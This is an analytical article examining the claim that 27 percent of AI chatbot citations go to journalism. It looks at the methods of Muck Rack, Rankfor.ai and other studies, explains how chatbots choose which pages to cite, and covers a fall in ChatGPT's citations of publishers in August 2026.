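# How often AI chatbots cite journalism: the 27 percent figure and the studies around it

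## What Rzeczpospolita reported, and how a chatbot comes to cite a page

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. Most of them can search the web while preparing an answer, and they then usually show links to web pages beside it. People who study these links call them citations. Since 2025, several companies have collected millions of citations and sorted them by type of website. The figure that matters most to newspapers is the share of citations that lead to journalism.

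On 24 August 2026, the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita published *Bez dziennikarzy AI byłaby tylko tubą marketingową. Boty stawiają na „Rzeczpospolitą”* (roughly, "Without journalists AI would be only a marketing mouthpiece. The bots back Rzeczpospolita"). In it, the reporter Michał Duszczyk wrote that more than 27 percent of all the links that language models cite come from traditional media. He called journalism the foundation of chatbot answers, complained that algorithms live off newsrooms while cutting them off from their readers, and asked who would pay for the news.

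The article combines three studies. Rankfor.ai, a platform whose results Rzeczpospolita was the first to publish, looked at what Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok cite in answers about companies, and traced nearly 21 percent of the citations to editorial articles. The 27 percent figure comes from *Generative Pulse* (2026), a press release of 7 May in which Muck Rack, a seller of public relations software, gave its results for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Meltwater, a media monitoring company, found 37.6 percent for news media. Duszczyk treats the Muck Rack and Meltwater findings as convergent. Both found that chatbots rarely cite paid-for content or press releases, but the three studies' figures vary widely, from 21 to nearly 38 percent, and the companies measured different things. Rankfor.ai, for instance, asked about particular businesses, while Muck Rack's questions covered 17 industries.

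Duszczyk concludes from Rankfor.ai's data alone that, without independent journalism, chatbots would simply relay marketing. When someone asks a chatbot about a company, the largest group of links goes to company websites, whose content is favorable to their owners 99.4 percent of the time. When the question concerns faults, controversies or management mistakes, 42 percent of the information comes from the press.

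That last step doesn't follow from the 42 percent figure alone. If 42 percent of the material on awkward questions comes from the press, the other 58 percent comes from sources the figure doesn't identify. Some may be company pages, and some may be court records, regulators' notices, forums or Wikipedia, which would still exist without newspapers (though a Wikipedia article on a corporate scandal usually relies on newspaper reports). The data support the narrower claim that the press is about twice as prominent a source on a company's failings as on companies in general.

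Rzeczpospolita has an interest in this result. Its headline presents the paper as a favourite of the chatbots, and Duszczyk quotes Rankfor.ai's chief executive, Dmitrij Żatuchin, saying that the paper's website appears in citations for two thirds of the brands in the study. Polish publishers are also in dispute with the large technology companies over payment, and a high figure helps their case. The companies that did the counting have reasons to like the result too. Muck Rack sells a product that public relations teams can use to track the journalists and outlets behind chatbot answers. Meltwater also serves public relations and marketing teams, according to its own description in *LinkedIn is the #2 most-cited source in AI answers* (2026). The numbers may still be right, but they should be checked more carefully than press releases usually are.

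Muck Rack's study rests on a sample of more than 25 million links, according to both Muck Rack and the trade publication MediaPost in *The AI Media Arena*. Duszczyk mistakenly gives the figure as more than 25 million prompts, that is, questions put to chatbots. In the study, ChatGPT averaged five links per answer, Gemini eight, and Claude thirteen in those answers where it gave any. At such rates, 25 million links come from somewhere between two and five million answers, whereas 25 million prompts would have produced well over 100 million links. This fits the first edition of the study, for which Muck Rack (2025) reported millions of links from hundreds of thousands of prompts. The mistake makes the study look bigger than it was but does not affect the 27 percent, which is a proportion of links.

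### From a question to a link

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe in their developer documentation how a chatbot comes to cite a page, and all three give the same order of events. Google uses the example question "Who won the euro 2024?", which refers to the men's European football championship.

The model first has to decide whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists the cases in which Claude does: recent events, current prices and scores, facts about organisations or people that may have changed, and explicit requests to look something up. Claude answers directly when the request involves established facts, mathematics, creative writing or small talk. Gemini does search in Google's example, but Spain won that final in July 2024, and the training data of any recent model probably include the result. A model that treated it as an established fact could answer correctly with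 no links, so the same question can add two citations to a study or none.

The researcher's choice of software also affects whether a chatbot searches the web. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a model on the company's current interface can choose whether to search, while the search models on an older interface always search before they respond. Anthropic lets developers make Claude more or less likely to search. Two studies that ask the "same" chatbot identical questions may therefore collect quite different numbers of links.

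If the model searches, it writes its own search queries. Gemini turns the football question into "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". Models change harder questions more. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer treatment. ChatGPT might first send a search company the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after going through the results, send "CHS-114 conference 2025", a phrase the researcher never typed. The query can also include the user's approximate location and facts that ChatGPT has saved from earlier conversations, so someone who once mentioned being vegan may get a search for vegan restaurants. A study that runs its prompts from fresh accounts in one place will miss this variation.

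The queries go to an index, a stored catalogue of pages that a search company's software has already visited. Gemini uses Google Search. OpenAI visits sites with its own program, OAI-SearchBot, and sometimes also passes queries to outside search providers. A publisher can block OAI-SearchBot, but OpenAI warns that the site will then not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a bare navigational link. The share of ChatGPT's links that leads to journalism therefore depends partly on whether newspapers allow OAI-SearchBot.

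The index returns a set of results, each with an address, a title and some text. Newer versions of Claude can write a small program that filters these results, so that only the relevant parts reach the model. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it. A model can also search more than once. Anthropic estimates that a question about a single fact takes one to three searches, and that a comparison of several things can take ten or more.

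The model then drafts the answer and attaches links to passages in it. In Google's example, the first sentence of Gemini's two-sentence answer says that Spain beat England 2-1 in the final and links to the news broadcaster Al Jazeera. The second says that this was Spain's record fourth title and links to UEFA, which runs the tournament. In the underlying data, each link comes with two numbers that mark where the supported passage starts and ends. The Al Jazeera page is journalism and the UEFA page, on most definitions, is not, but the UEFA page is in a part of the site labelled "news", so a crude sorting program could well classify it as journalism.

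Developers can influence which links reach this stage. OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for people who build their own citation systems, suggests telling the model to cite only results that support the text and to draw on sources from diverse domains. The instruction to diversify would tend to spread links over more websites and lower the count for any single newspaper.

Even in a finished answer, citations can be counted in more than one way. An earlier version of Google's documentation has the same two sentences about Spain, but its second sentence links to both pages. Journalism's share is 50 percent if each page is counted once, because one of the two pages is journalistic, and 67 percent if every link is counted, because two of the three links go to Al Jazeera.

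### Retrieved pages, cited pages and training data

In Google's sample response, Gemini cites two web pages for the winner of Euro 2024. A search for the winner matches many more pages, but the response does not list them. Anyone outside Google who counts Gemini's links therefore cannot tell how many newspaper reports turned up in the search but were missing from the answer.

OpenAI gives developers more information. A field named "sources" lists every address the model consulted, and OpenAI notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations. In the ChatGPT app, a button with the same name opens a panel of cited pages and "other relevant links", so a researcher who copies the whole panel will count pages that the answer never cites. The term "citation" is even broader for Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI explains that when a developer switches off links inside the text, the remaining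 annotations list only sources that the search came across. Comparisons between chatbots, including Rankfor.ai's, are sound only if they count the same kind of link for each.

A model does not cite its training data, the text it learned from before anyone asked it a question. OpenAI uses one crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for search and another, GPTBot, to collect material that may go into training. OpenAI says a site can allow one and block the other. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot may be cited thousands of times while contributing nothing new to training through OpenAI's crawler. If it reversed those settings, its archive could inform many answers without ever appearing as a source in ChatGPT's search results.

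Duszczyk conflates these two routes. Rzeczpospolita's article reports that chatbots cite pages from the past seven days disproportionately often, and concludes that without reporters' daily work the models' knowledge bases would go out of date at once. But fresh pages reach an answer through web search, and publishing them doesn't change what a model has already learned in training. It would be more accurate to say that a chatbot with no new reporting to find would have much less to offer on current events.

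A count of links covers only cited pages. If Claude explains an old corporate fraud without searching, the answer adds nothing to journalism's total, even if the model learned about the fraud from years of newspaper coverage. A link to a newspaper also does not prove that the answer needed the newspaper, since the model may have produced the same sentence without it. Checking this requires comparing answers with the cited pages. The claim that journalism is the "foundation of chatbot answers" concerns both what models learned from it and whether their answers depend on the pages they cite, so the 27 percent figure can neither establish nor refute it.

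### Journalism share and response share

The 27 percent figure is a journalism share, which is the number of links to journalistic pages divided by the number of all links the chatbots cited in the study. The response share is the percentage of answers that cite at least one journalistic page. The two measures can differ greatly for the same set of answers. Suppose a chatbot answers four questions as follows.

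| Answer | Links | Links to journalism |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 |

The journalism share is 3 out of 20, or 15 percent. The response share is 3 out of 4, or 75 percent. If all three journalistic links had been in answer A, the journalism share would still be 15 percent, but the response share would fall to 25 percent. Answer D, which has no links, lowers the response share but doesn't affect the journalism share. This matters a good deal for a chatbot such as Claude, because 45 percent of its answers had no links by Muck Rack's count.

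If every answer has the same number of links, the share of answers that cite journalism cannot be lower than journalism's share of all links, and with five or more links per answer it will normally be much higher. This casts some doubt on a figure in the full text of Muck Rack's May study, which a Chinese document site carries as *2026 AI“阅读习惯”洞察报告* (2026). It reports that questions about industry trends "cite journalism in 46% of responses", and MediaPost lists rates between 18 and 25 percent for the other five types of question. As worded, these are shares of answers, but they cluster so closely around the 27 percent for links that they are more likely mislabeled shares of links.

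Rzeczpospolita's article has the same problem. Duszczyk puts editorial articles at nearly 21 percent of Rankfor.ai's citations, then writes that Gemini used journalistic sources in more than 21 percent of its answers and ChatGPT in only 11 percent. Taken literally, this means that almost four in five of Gemini's answers used no journalistic sources. But the 21 percent probably refers to links, in which case most of those answers may have cited a newspaper.

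## Muck Rack's study, the source of the 27 percent

Muck Rack runs a database of journalists and sells software for pitching stories to them and measuring the coverage that results. By Muck Rack's own count, more than 5,000 companies used its products in 2025. In July of that year it published the first edition of *What Is AI Reading?*, the study behind the 27 percent, and announced Generative Pulse, a product that tracks how brands appear in chatbot answers. A second edition followed in December 2025 and a third in May 2026. (A fourth, from October 2026, has a lower figure for journalism.)

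For the December edition, Muck Rack compared the journalists public relations people pitch most often with those chatbots cite most often for a particular brand. The average overlap was 2 percent. This result gives public relations teams a reason to use Generative Pulse, which offers to show them the journalists that chatbots cite.

### The questions and the chatbots

The basic method has stayed the same. Muck Rack puts a large set of questions to several chatbots that can search the web, collects the links in their answers, and categorizes each link. The slides of the December edition, *What is AI Reading?* (2025), include 56 of the questions, which Muck Rack describes as a random selection. Examples include "What features should I look for in a Tumi laptop bag?" and "What's the return policy for On Running products if they don't fit right?" A few are less about shopping, such as "What are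 some of the best practices for maintaining good equine health?"

Of the 56 questions, 38 name a company or brand. If the selection really was random, probably between 55 and 80 percent of the whole prompt set does too. Most of the others are requests for help choosing a product or service. None of the 56 is about an election, a war, a court case or anything else that would normally lead a newspaper's front page.

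The 27 percent describes answers to questions that consumers and business customers might ask. A share that high is a little surprising for such questions, and questions about current events would presumably raise it. But people also ask chatbots for help with homework, code and personal problems, for which newspapers are less useful, so the share for real users' questions could be higher or lower.

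In July 2025 Muck Rack tested two models for each chatbot, the second smaller and cheaper: GPT-4o and 4o-mini for ChatGPT, Pro and Flash for Gemini, and Sonnet and Haiku for Claude. The December slides also list Perplexity, an AI search engine, among the systems tested, but most of the results compare only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The May edition covers those three.

David Clare, in *The 84% myth*, objects that the study leaves out the AI search that most people use, namely Google's AI Overviews (summaries shown with search results) and AI Mode (conversational search). Clare is a director at the public relations agency Fire on the Hill, which tracks brands in chatbot answers for its clients. His objection is fair, because a figure for "AI" that excludes these products misses a very large part of what people see. Gemini also uses Google Search, but it doesn't necessarily pick the same links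 as AI Overviews.

### Three editions compared

Axios (2025), an American news site, published the July results by category. MediaPost's *Go To The Source* supplements the slides for December, and PR Daily's *The Scoop* supplements them for May. All shares in the table are percentages of links.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links analysed | over 1 million | over 1 million | over 25 million |
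| Journalism | 27 | 24.7 | 27 |
| Other companies' blogs and pages | 37 | 24.5 | 24 |
| Encyclopedias and aggregators | 7 | not given | 17.4 |
| Owned media | 9 | about 12 | 13.7 |
| Press releases | 1.2 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Paid and advertorial | 2 | no such category | 0.3 |
| All earned media | 89 | 82 | 84 |
| All unpaid media | 95 | 94 | 99 |

The December figure for owned media is the difference between the unpaid and earned shares. Muck Rack uses "aggregators" to mean sites that compile information from elsewhere, such as Visual Capitalist and Wikipedia.

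The December slides look unfinished. One has the note "Need to workshop it a bit", and another has a note that the numbers may change slightly. But the main figures match those in Muck Rack's press release for that edition, *Earned Media Still Drives Generative AI Citations as Press Release Visibility Grows*: 94 percent for unpaid media, 82 percent for earned media and a fivefold rise in press releases. For journalism, the release gives only a range of 20 to 30 percent, but MediaPost's figure of 24.7 percent matches the "just under 25%" on the slides.

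According to one slide's misleading headline, chatbots cited management consulting companies 35 percent less often than in July. The 35 percent is actually the fall for the whole category of other companies' blogs and pages, from 37 to 24 percent of links. Consulting firms were part of that fall, but the slide gives no separate number for them.

Muck Rack argues that the steady results for journalism and earned media point to consistent patterns that don't depend on a particular model update. But journalism's share fell from 27 to 24.7 percent and then returned to 27, and with a million links or more, chance can hardly explain those changes. Something changed each time, whether in the chatbots, the questions or how the links were sorted, so the evidence for consistent patterns is weaker than it looks.

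Muck Rack sorted its questions differently in July 2025 and May 2026, and the questions themselves probably changed too. In July 2025, according to Axios, the types included fact searches, current event updates, and brainstorming or creative tasks. The May 2026 types are more commercial: industry trends, due diligence, finding a solution to a problem, "best of" lists, how-to questions and comparisons.

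The shares of other kinds of source changed sharply. Other companies' pages lost a third of their share between July and May, while encyclopedias and aggregators more than doubled theirs. Muck Rack's December slides describe the mix as still changing: Wikipedia led in August until ChatGPT began citing it less, and for a few weeks in November Gemini cited YouTube far more than before, then abruptly stopped. Because the mix changed so much, the identical 27 percent in July and May may be partly a coincidence, and "roughly a quarter" is a safer summary of the three editions.

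### Why the unpaid share rose to 99 percent

The unpaid share went from 95 to 94 percent and then, in early 2026, to 99 percent. The rise came mainly from a change in the number of press releases. Chatbots had cited very little advertising before then.

Companies write press releases and often pay wire services to distribute them, and Muck Rack counts them as paid media. In December, as MediaPost pointed out, press releases were the only "paid" channel. They made up 6 percent of links, leaving 94 percent unpaid. In May they made up 1.1 percent and sponsored content another 0.3 percent, leaving 98.6 percent unpaid, or about 99. McCormick (2026), in *What is AI actually reading*, quotes Muck Rack's explanation that press releases fell mostly because ChatGPT cited them less often. The rise from 94 to 99 percent therefore seems to reflect a real change in behaviour, almost all of it in how often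 press releases are cited.

The categories also changed between July and December. The July list, reproduced in beSpacific's *What is AI Reading*, has a heading for paid and advertorial content that covers sponsored articles, pages with marketing intent and sales landing pages. The December list has no such heading. Muck Rack may have moved some of the landing pages to owned media, since a company's landing page for its own product fits just as well there. That could help explain why owned media grew from 9 to about 12 percent, though chatbots may also have cited more company pages.

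The July figure was also less precise than the table suggests. Muck Rack reported it as "more than 95%", but the rounded categories add up to about 97%. On that basis, the unpaid share fell by about three points by December, because press releases gained nearly five points while the paid category, which had accounted for about two, disappeared.

The December slides contain two figures for press releases, both of which rose fivefold. Links to the three big distribution sites, PR Newswire, Business Wire and GlobeNewswire, rose from 0.2 to 1 percent of the total, while press releases on any site rose from 1.2 to about 6 percent. The executive summary uses the 1 percent figure as if it covered all press releases, which understates their share by a factor of about six.

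### The 84 percent for earned media

The study's most popular number among public relations people is the 84 percent for earned media. Many of them use that term for press coverage that a company gets without paying for it, but Muck Rack's category is much wider. Journalism makes up about a third of it, and the rest is other companies' pages, Wikipedia and similar sites, government, academic research and social platforms. Clare points out that each chatbot's most cited site is Wikipedia, PubMed Central (a free archive of medical research) or Reddit, and that public relations teams don't get coverage on any of these by pitching stories. Clare's own agency also finds that journalism accounts for closer to a quarter of citations.

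Muck Rack vice presidents Dzugan and Zebian replied in *What does 'earned' mean in the age of AI?* and conceded that "earned" is probably not a perfect label. They noted that Muck Rack always publishes the separate categories, and said its research has never claimed that media relations drives 84 percent of a brand's visibility in AI. In their view, the figure shows that most cited pages belong to someone other than the brand. They cited a study by the software company AirOps, which found that 85 percent of 21,311 brand mentions came from third-party sources.

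That is a reasonable reading of the data, but Muck Rack has encouraged a stronger one in its publicity. In its May press release, the company says that chatbot answers about products and industries are shaped "almost entirely by editorial and earned coverage". Chief executive Greg Galant says in the release that the results validate communications teams' work to earn coverage in the right outlets.

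Another weakness of the definition is that it counts a company's page as owned only if the question targets that company or its product. One sample question asks whether any luxury hotels in Europe provide personalised concierge services. Because it names no hotel, a link to a hotel's own website would count as earned media under the definition as worded. Eighteen of the 56 sample questions name no company, so the 84 percent may include many pages in which companies describe themselves.

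Dzugan and Zebian also argue that counting links understates journalism's role, because Wikipedia relies on journalism. They examined the Wikipedia pages of 489 large American companies in the S&P 500 share index and found that 60 percent of the 58,490 references led to journalism. The general point is sound, but the 60 percent comes from a kind of page that chatbots seldom cite. *Proving PR's Power*, Natan Edelsburg's slide presentation of the July 2025 results for Muck Rack, reports that only 9 percent of the chatbots' Wikipedia links went to pages about brands or companies. Most led to broad topics such as aeronautics and winemaking. An article on winemaking probably draws less on newspapers than one on a listed company, so the 60 percent can't be applied to all the Wikipedia links in the study.

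### 27 percent of all links

Some summaries of the study give the 27 percent as a share of only some links. The July executive summary, in beSpacific's copy, says that more than 95 percent of cited links are unpaid, then continues, "Of those, over 27% of links are journalistic content." Taken literally, this makes journalism 0.95 × 0.27, or 25.7 percent, of all links. Stacker, a company that distributes brands' articles to news outlets, gives journalism's share as 27 percent of *earned* citations in *What is AI Reading Now & What it Means for Your Content Strategy*. Earned citations are 84 percent of the total, so journalism would be only 0.84 × 0.27, or 22.7 percent, of all links. Rzeczpospolita's introduction applies the figure to all links, but a later sentence could be read as applying it only to the earned 84 percent.

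Muck Rack's 27 percent is a share of all links cited, not just unpaid ones. The July categories that Axios published include marketing content and press releases, and they add up to exactly 100 percent with journalism at 27. They would not if the 27 were a share of unpaid links only. Edelsburg's slides also put journalism at 27 percent of links cited by AI, and the May press release refers to "all links cited".

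The phrase "of those" is also misleading elsewhere in the July material, because the summary was carelessly worded. The press release says that 85 percent of the unpaid links are earned, which would make earned media about 81 percent of all links, but Muck Rack's slides give 89 percent and the Axios categories add up to 88 percent.

Axios introduced a different confusion by writing that 27 percent of "inquiries" cite news stories, which treats a share of citations as a share of answers. One answer can cite a newspaper, a government site and Wikipedia, so percentages of answers would normally add up to far more than 100. Muck Rack did publish one share of answers in July 2025, when it reported that half of all answers cited at least one earned source. Since all journalism counts as earned, at most half of the answers in that edition can have cited journalism.

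### "Journalistic" pages and "traditional media"

Muck Rack defines its journalistic category in one line, as news sites and other journalistic coverage. Rzeczpospolita called it "traditional media", which suggests a narrower group of newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies.

In the May edition, according to MediaPost, the media outlets that Claude cited most were U.S. News & World Report, Yahoo Finance, Bankrate, Consumer Reports and The Motley Fool. Bankrate compares mortgages, savings accounts and credit cards, and The Motley Fool sells investment advice. Gemini's top five were Forbes, Healthline, Business Insider, The Points Guy and Substack. The Points Guy covers airline miles and credit card rewards, and Substack is a platform on which anyone can publish a newsletter. Many of these sites employ journalists who do careful work. But an article on the best savings accounts is a long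 way from the reporting on corporate failings that Rzeczpospolita had in mind. (MediaPost's list for ChatGPT includes Wikipedia and YouTube, so it is probably a ranking of all websites.)

Muck Rack's data on individual outlets show a similar pattern. In *Which journalists and news outlets are most cited by AI answer engines?*, Ponsford (2026) reported rankings based on 15 million citations from Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and ChatGPT, a quarter of which were journalistic. Reuters came first worldwide, but only four general news outlets made the list of most cited publications. Among British titles, The Guardian came first and Homes and Gardens second, and ten trade titles also appeared, two of them about the coffee business. Only two of the 18 most cited journalists on the list Muck Rack shared wrote for general news publications.

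These rankings don't show how much of the 27 percent goes to traditional news organisations. The journalism links in the May edition were spread over more than 20,000 outlets, so thousands of small newspapers could together receive more links than the top-ranked sites. Traditional newspapers also publish a lot of consumer advice, and a link to one counts as journalism whether the page is an investigation or a product recommendation. "Journalistic websites" would have been a safer description for Rzeczpospolita to use.

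### How much each chatbot counts

Muck Rack pools the links from all three chatbots, so a chatbot that gives more links has more influence on the result. In the May edition ChatGPT cited sources in 96 percent of its answers, Gemini in 82 percent and Claude in 55 percent. Suppose that each chatbot received the same number of questions, and that the averages of five, eight and thirteen links cover only answers with links. Then 100 questions would produce:

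- ChatGPT: 96 × 5 = 480 links, or 26 percent of the total
- Gemini: 82 × 8 = 656 links, or 35 percent
- Claude: 55 × 13 = 715 links, or 39 percent

Claude thus supplies the most links even though it cites nothing in almost half of its answers. ChatGPT, which has far more users, supplies the fewest. The pooled figure fairly describes the links Muck Rack collected, but estimating what the public sees would require weighting each chatbot by how often people use it.

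Weighting the chatbots by how much people use them could make a large difference. If, for illustration, journalism made up 35 percent of ChatGPT's links, 27 percent of Gemini's and 20 percent of Claude's, Muck Rack's pooling method would give a journalism share of 26 percent. If people got 80 percent of their answers from ChatGPT, 15 percent from Gemini and 5 percent from Claude, weighting by use would raise ChatGPT's share of the links to 74 percent and the journalism share to 32 percent. If ChatGPT's and Claude's journalism shares were swapped, the pooled figure would be 28 percent and the weighted figure 22 percent.

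It isn't obvious which case is closer to the truth. In July 2025, according to Axios, ChatGPT cited news the most and Claude the least. According to Edelsburg's slides, Claude cited Reuters one-fiftieth as often as ChatGPT did and one-twentieth as often as Gemini. In more recent data from Rankfor.ai, published by Rzeczpospolita, Gemini cited the press about twice as often as ChatGPT. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the chatbots.

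The chatbots also cite very different sites. In the May edition, Axios was among ChatGPT's three most cited sites in 13 of 17 industries, and no other news outlet did this with any chatbot. Axios disclosed in its report on the July edition that it has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, but Muck Rack's data can't show whether the agreement explains Axios's ranking.

Reddit was Gemini's most cited site, yet Muck Rack counted only 16 Reddit links from ChatGPT and none from Claude. If ChatGPT supplied a quarter of the 25 million links, that is 16 out of more than six million. The cause looks like a technical block or a setting in the test, since a mere preference for other sites would still leave many more Reddit links. The absence of Reddit links can raise the share that goes to news sites, whether or not links to other sites replace them.

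### Differences by question and industry

The type of question affects the result more than the industry does. In May, journalism's share was 46 percent for questions about industry trends, 25 percent for due diligence, 24 percent for finding a solution to a problem and 23 percent for "best of" questions. It was 19 percent for how-to questions and 18 percent for comparisons. Muck Rack's explanation is that chatbots use news coverage when someone asks what is happening in an industry, and reference material and company pages when someone asks how to do something. The July edition had a similar result, with journalism making up 49 percent of links for questions that implied a need for recent information, such as one about car rental shortages in the United States.

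The overall 27 percent therefore depends heavily on how many industry trend questions Muck Rack chose to ask. A simple average of the six question types is about 26 percent. Without the trend questions it falls to 22 percent, and if they made up half of the prompt set it would rise to about 34 percent. These calculations assume that every type produces the same number of links. Each result would be valid for some set of questions, but the study doesn't show which set best matches what people ask.

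Among industries, media and entertainment had the highest figure, at 36 percent, followed by finance and insurance at 32. Healthcare was at 22 percent, manufacturing at 19 and education at 18. In education and manufacturing, chatbots often cited academic research instead. The figures for all 17 industries average 26.8 percent, almost exactly journalism's overall share of links. Muck Rack's report describes them as percentages of queries that cite journalism, but the close match suggests that they are shares of links, like the figures for the types of question.

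Chatbots cite company pages most often when answering narrow factual questions. Muck Rack's December slides give the example of a question about the warranty on Keurig coffee machines, for which the manufacturer is the obvious source. When asked which kind of coffee maker to buy, chatbots rely more on reviews and other outside coverage. Press releases appear almost only in answers about industry trends, where chatbots cite them 3.5 times as often as in answers to "best of" questions.

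### How old the cited pages are

Rzeczpospolita emphasised the finding that chatbots favour pages from the past seven days. The December edition partly supports this. For ChatGPT and Claude, about 4 percent of all citations went to pages less than a week old, more than to pages from any other week. Pages less than two weeks old accounted for about 5 percent, and pages less than a month old for 8 percent. Half of all citations went to pages from the last 11 months, and most of the other half to pages from the three years before that.

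The advantage of new pages wears off quickly. Pages in their second week receive only about 1 percent of citations, and each later week of age, up to 11 months, accounts for about the same share on average. A brand-new page is perhaps four times as likely to be cited as one from an ordinary week earlier in the year. But 92 percent of the citations went to pages more than a month old. For the kinds of questions Muck Rack asks, chatbots cite work from the past few years much more than this week's reporting. Muck Rack also saw some evidence at the end of November 2025 that the preference for the newest pages was weakening.

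Those figures cover every kind of page. For journalism alone, Edelsburg reported in July 2025 that 56 percent of ChatGPT's citations and 36 percent of Claude's were less than a year old. In May 2026, according to PR Daily, 57 percent of journalism citations with a known publication date were less than a year old. Citations dropped sharply once an article was more than six months old, and answers about industry trends often cited articles newer than that. Stacker, using Muck Rack data released in 2026, says ChatGPT tends to cite pages less than a week old, while Claude tends to cite pages about ten weeks old. This claim needs some caution because Stacker sells content distribution and got the 27 percent wrong.

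The date on a web page doesn't always show how old its text is. A site that compares mortgage rates may update the same article every few days and change the date each time. If Muck Rack's software reads that date, it counts the page as new even when nearly all the text is years old. Bankrate and similar sites rank high among the journalistic sources, so some of the apparent preference for new journalism may be a preference for old pages that publishers keep updating.

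## The fall in citations of publishers during 2026

The 27 percent figure may already have been out of date when Rzeczpospolita printed it. Muck Rack's fourth edition, from October 2026, puts journalism at 22 percent of citations in September, down from about 27 percent in May. ChatGPT began to cite publishers much less in the second week of August.

The October figures come from *Earned Media and AI Citations* (Moraru, 2026), an article on the trade site Everything-PR. Moraru works for 5WPR, a public relations agency, and reports them secondhand. The May figures he uses for comparison match Muck Rack's own, which is some reason to trust the rest. *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR* (Pachal, 2026) puts journalism at 20 to 30 percent of links, a range too wide to confirm or contradict a fall.

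The October edition covers 207 million citations from more than 40 million answers, according to Moraru. Owned media rose from 13.7 to 15.2 percent, while earned media stayed at roughly 84 percent. Since the earned share barely changed, most of what journalism lost must have gone to other earned media, such as government sites, encyclopedias or other companies' pages.

### Comparing May with September

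A bigger sample makes an estimate more precise but doesn't by itself make it lower. Some of the October results come from a much smaller September sample of 1,020 prompts per chatbot. If the 22 percent figure does too, it is based on perhaps 20,000 links and has a margin of error of around one point. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a five-point fall.

The choice of questions could explain the fall. Without the industry trend questions, the May figure would also have been about 22 percent, so asking fewer of them might have been enough to cause it.

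The October edition also includes Perplexity, which the May edition left out. If Perplexity cites little news, adding it lowers the overall journalism share even if the other chatbots behave as before. In the example below, the link counts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the earlier estimates from the May edition. The journalism shares and both Perplexity figures are invented.

| | Links per 100 questions | Journalism share | Links to journalism |
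|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 480 | 30% | 144 |
| Gemini | 656 | 27% | 177 |
| Claude | 715 | 25% | 179 |
| Total without Perplexity | 1,851 | 27% | 500 |
| Perplexity | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |
| Total with Perplexity | 2,851 | 22% | 620 |

In general, if Perplexity supplies a fraction *w* of all links and *p* percent of its links go to journalism, the new overall percentage is *wp* + (1 − *w*) × 27. Even if Perplexity never cited journalism, it would have to supply about 19 percent of all links to bring the overall figure down to 22 percent. The example produces seven links per question, but the October totals work out at about five per answer, so the real mix must be different.

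The December 2025 edition, which also covered Perplexity, allows a rough check. Journalism's share in that edition was 24.7 percent, according to MarTech Series' *Earned Media Accounts for 25% of All Large Language Model Citations*. If that total includes Perplexity's links, the fairer comparison is between December and September, and the fall is under three points instead of five. Jarboe (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini & Claude Lead AI Visibility*, recommends giving Perplexity less weight when tracking brands in AI search because it can distort the scores. Muck Rack could avoid the problem by publishing a total for the three chatbots it covered in May.

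### ChatGPT in August 2026

There is also good evidence of a real change. Searchable, a company that tracks how more than 5,000 brands appear in chatbot answers, compared ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7 August with those from 9 to 13 August. Its *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026) reports an overnight change on 8 August. For 266,182 prompts that ran in both periods, the number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. The share of ChatGPT's self-written searches that were restricted to one named website rose from 0.2 percent before 8 August to 18 percent afterwards.

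Searchable then compared each type of site's share of the pages consulted and of the links in the answer text. The changes in the table are relative to the earlier share, so −50% would mean that a type of site had lost half its share.

| Type of site | Change in share of citations | Change in share of pages consulted |
|---|---|---|
| The brand's own pages | +80% | −5% |
| Institutions | +35% | +54% |
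| Competitors' pages | +9% | +14% |
| Editorial | −60% | −36% |
| Review platforms | −69% | −27% |
| Forums | −79% | −19% |

Editorial pages' share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 60 percent within days. The number of citations they received fell by about a third from the week before, because ChatGPT gave 1.68 times as many citations in total (0.40 × 1.68 = 0.67).

Searchable describes the sites that lost share mainly as consumer review sites that earn commissions on the products they recommend. Forbes's share of the pages consulted fell by about half, and the technology site TechRadar's by almost three quarters. The share of the US Food and Drug Administration's website rose more than fivefold. This shift matters for the 27 percent figure because Forbes, Healthline and Bankrate were among the outlets chatbots cited most in Muck Rack's May edition. When ChatGPT answers a question about savings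 accounts by citing a regulator's website instead of Bankrate, Muck Rack's journalism share falls, even if ChatGPT cites as much political and business reporting as before.

It isn't certain that ChatGPT started consulting more pages. Searchable read the list of consulted pages from a panel in the app, and OpenAI may have started showing more of the pages ChatGPT was already consulting. The citation figures don't have this weakness, because they come from the text of the answer.

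Brandlight's *The Direct Line* (2026) gives independent support for the fall. Brandlight, which serves brands that want to appear in chatbot answers, measured about 569,000 prompts in five American industries. It sorted ChatGPT's citations into the brand in question, its competitors and third parties, a group that includes newspapers but also Wikipedia, Reddit, regulators and everyone else. The third-party share fell in all five industries between 9 and 16 August, most steeply in health insurance, from 69.7 to 50.3 percent. Across the five, it fell from 62.9 percent before the change to 48.7 percent on 2 September. The share in a comparison engine, in most cases a model whose version stayed fixed, moved by no more than 1.4 points in any industry in the first week, so a change in the questions or in the web itself is an unlikely cause.

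In four of the five industries in Brandlight's figures, ChatGPT cited third parties more often than the week before, but their share of citations fell because citations of other pages grew faster. Some of the lost share was probably Reddit's, since Reddit nearly disappeared from ChatGPT's answers on 14 August.

Most of the gain in Brandlight's data went to competitors' pages. Muck Rack counts a competitor's page as earned media, so a shift from newspapers to competitors would lower journalism's share without changing the 84 percent share for earned media. Searchable found that the brand's own pages gained the most, which would raise the share of owned media. The October edition shows a steady earned share and a small rise in owned media, which is consistent with either study if the change is limited to ChatGPT.

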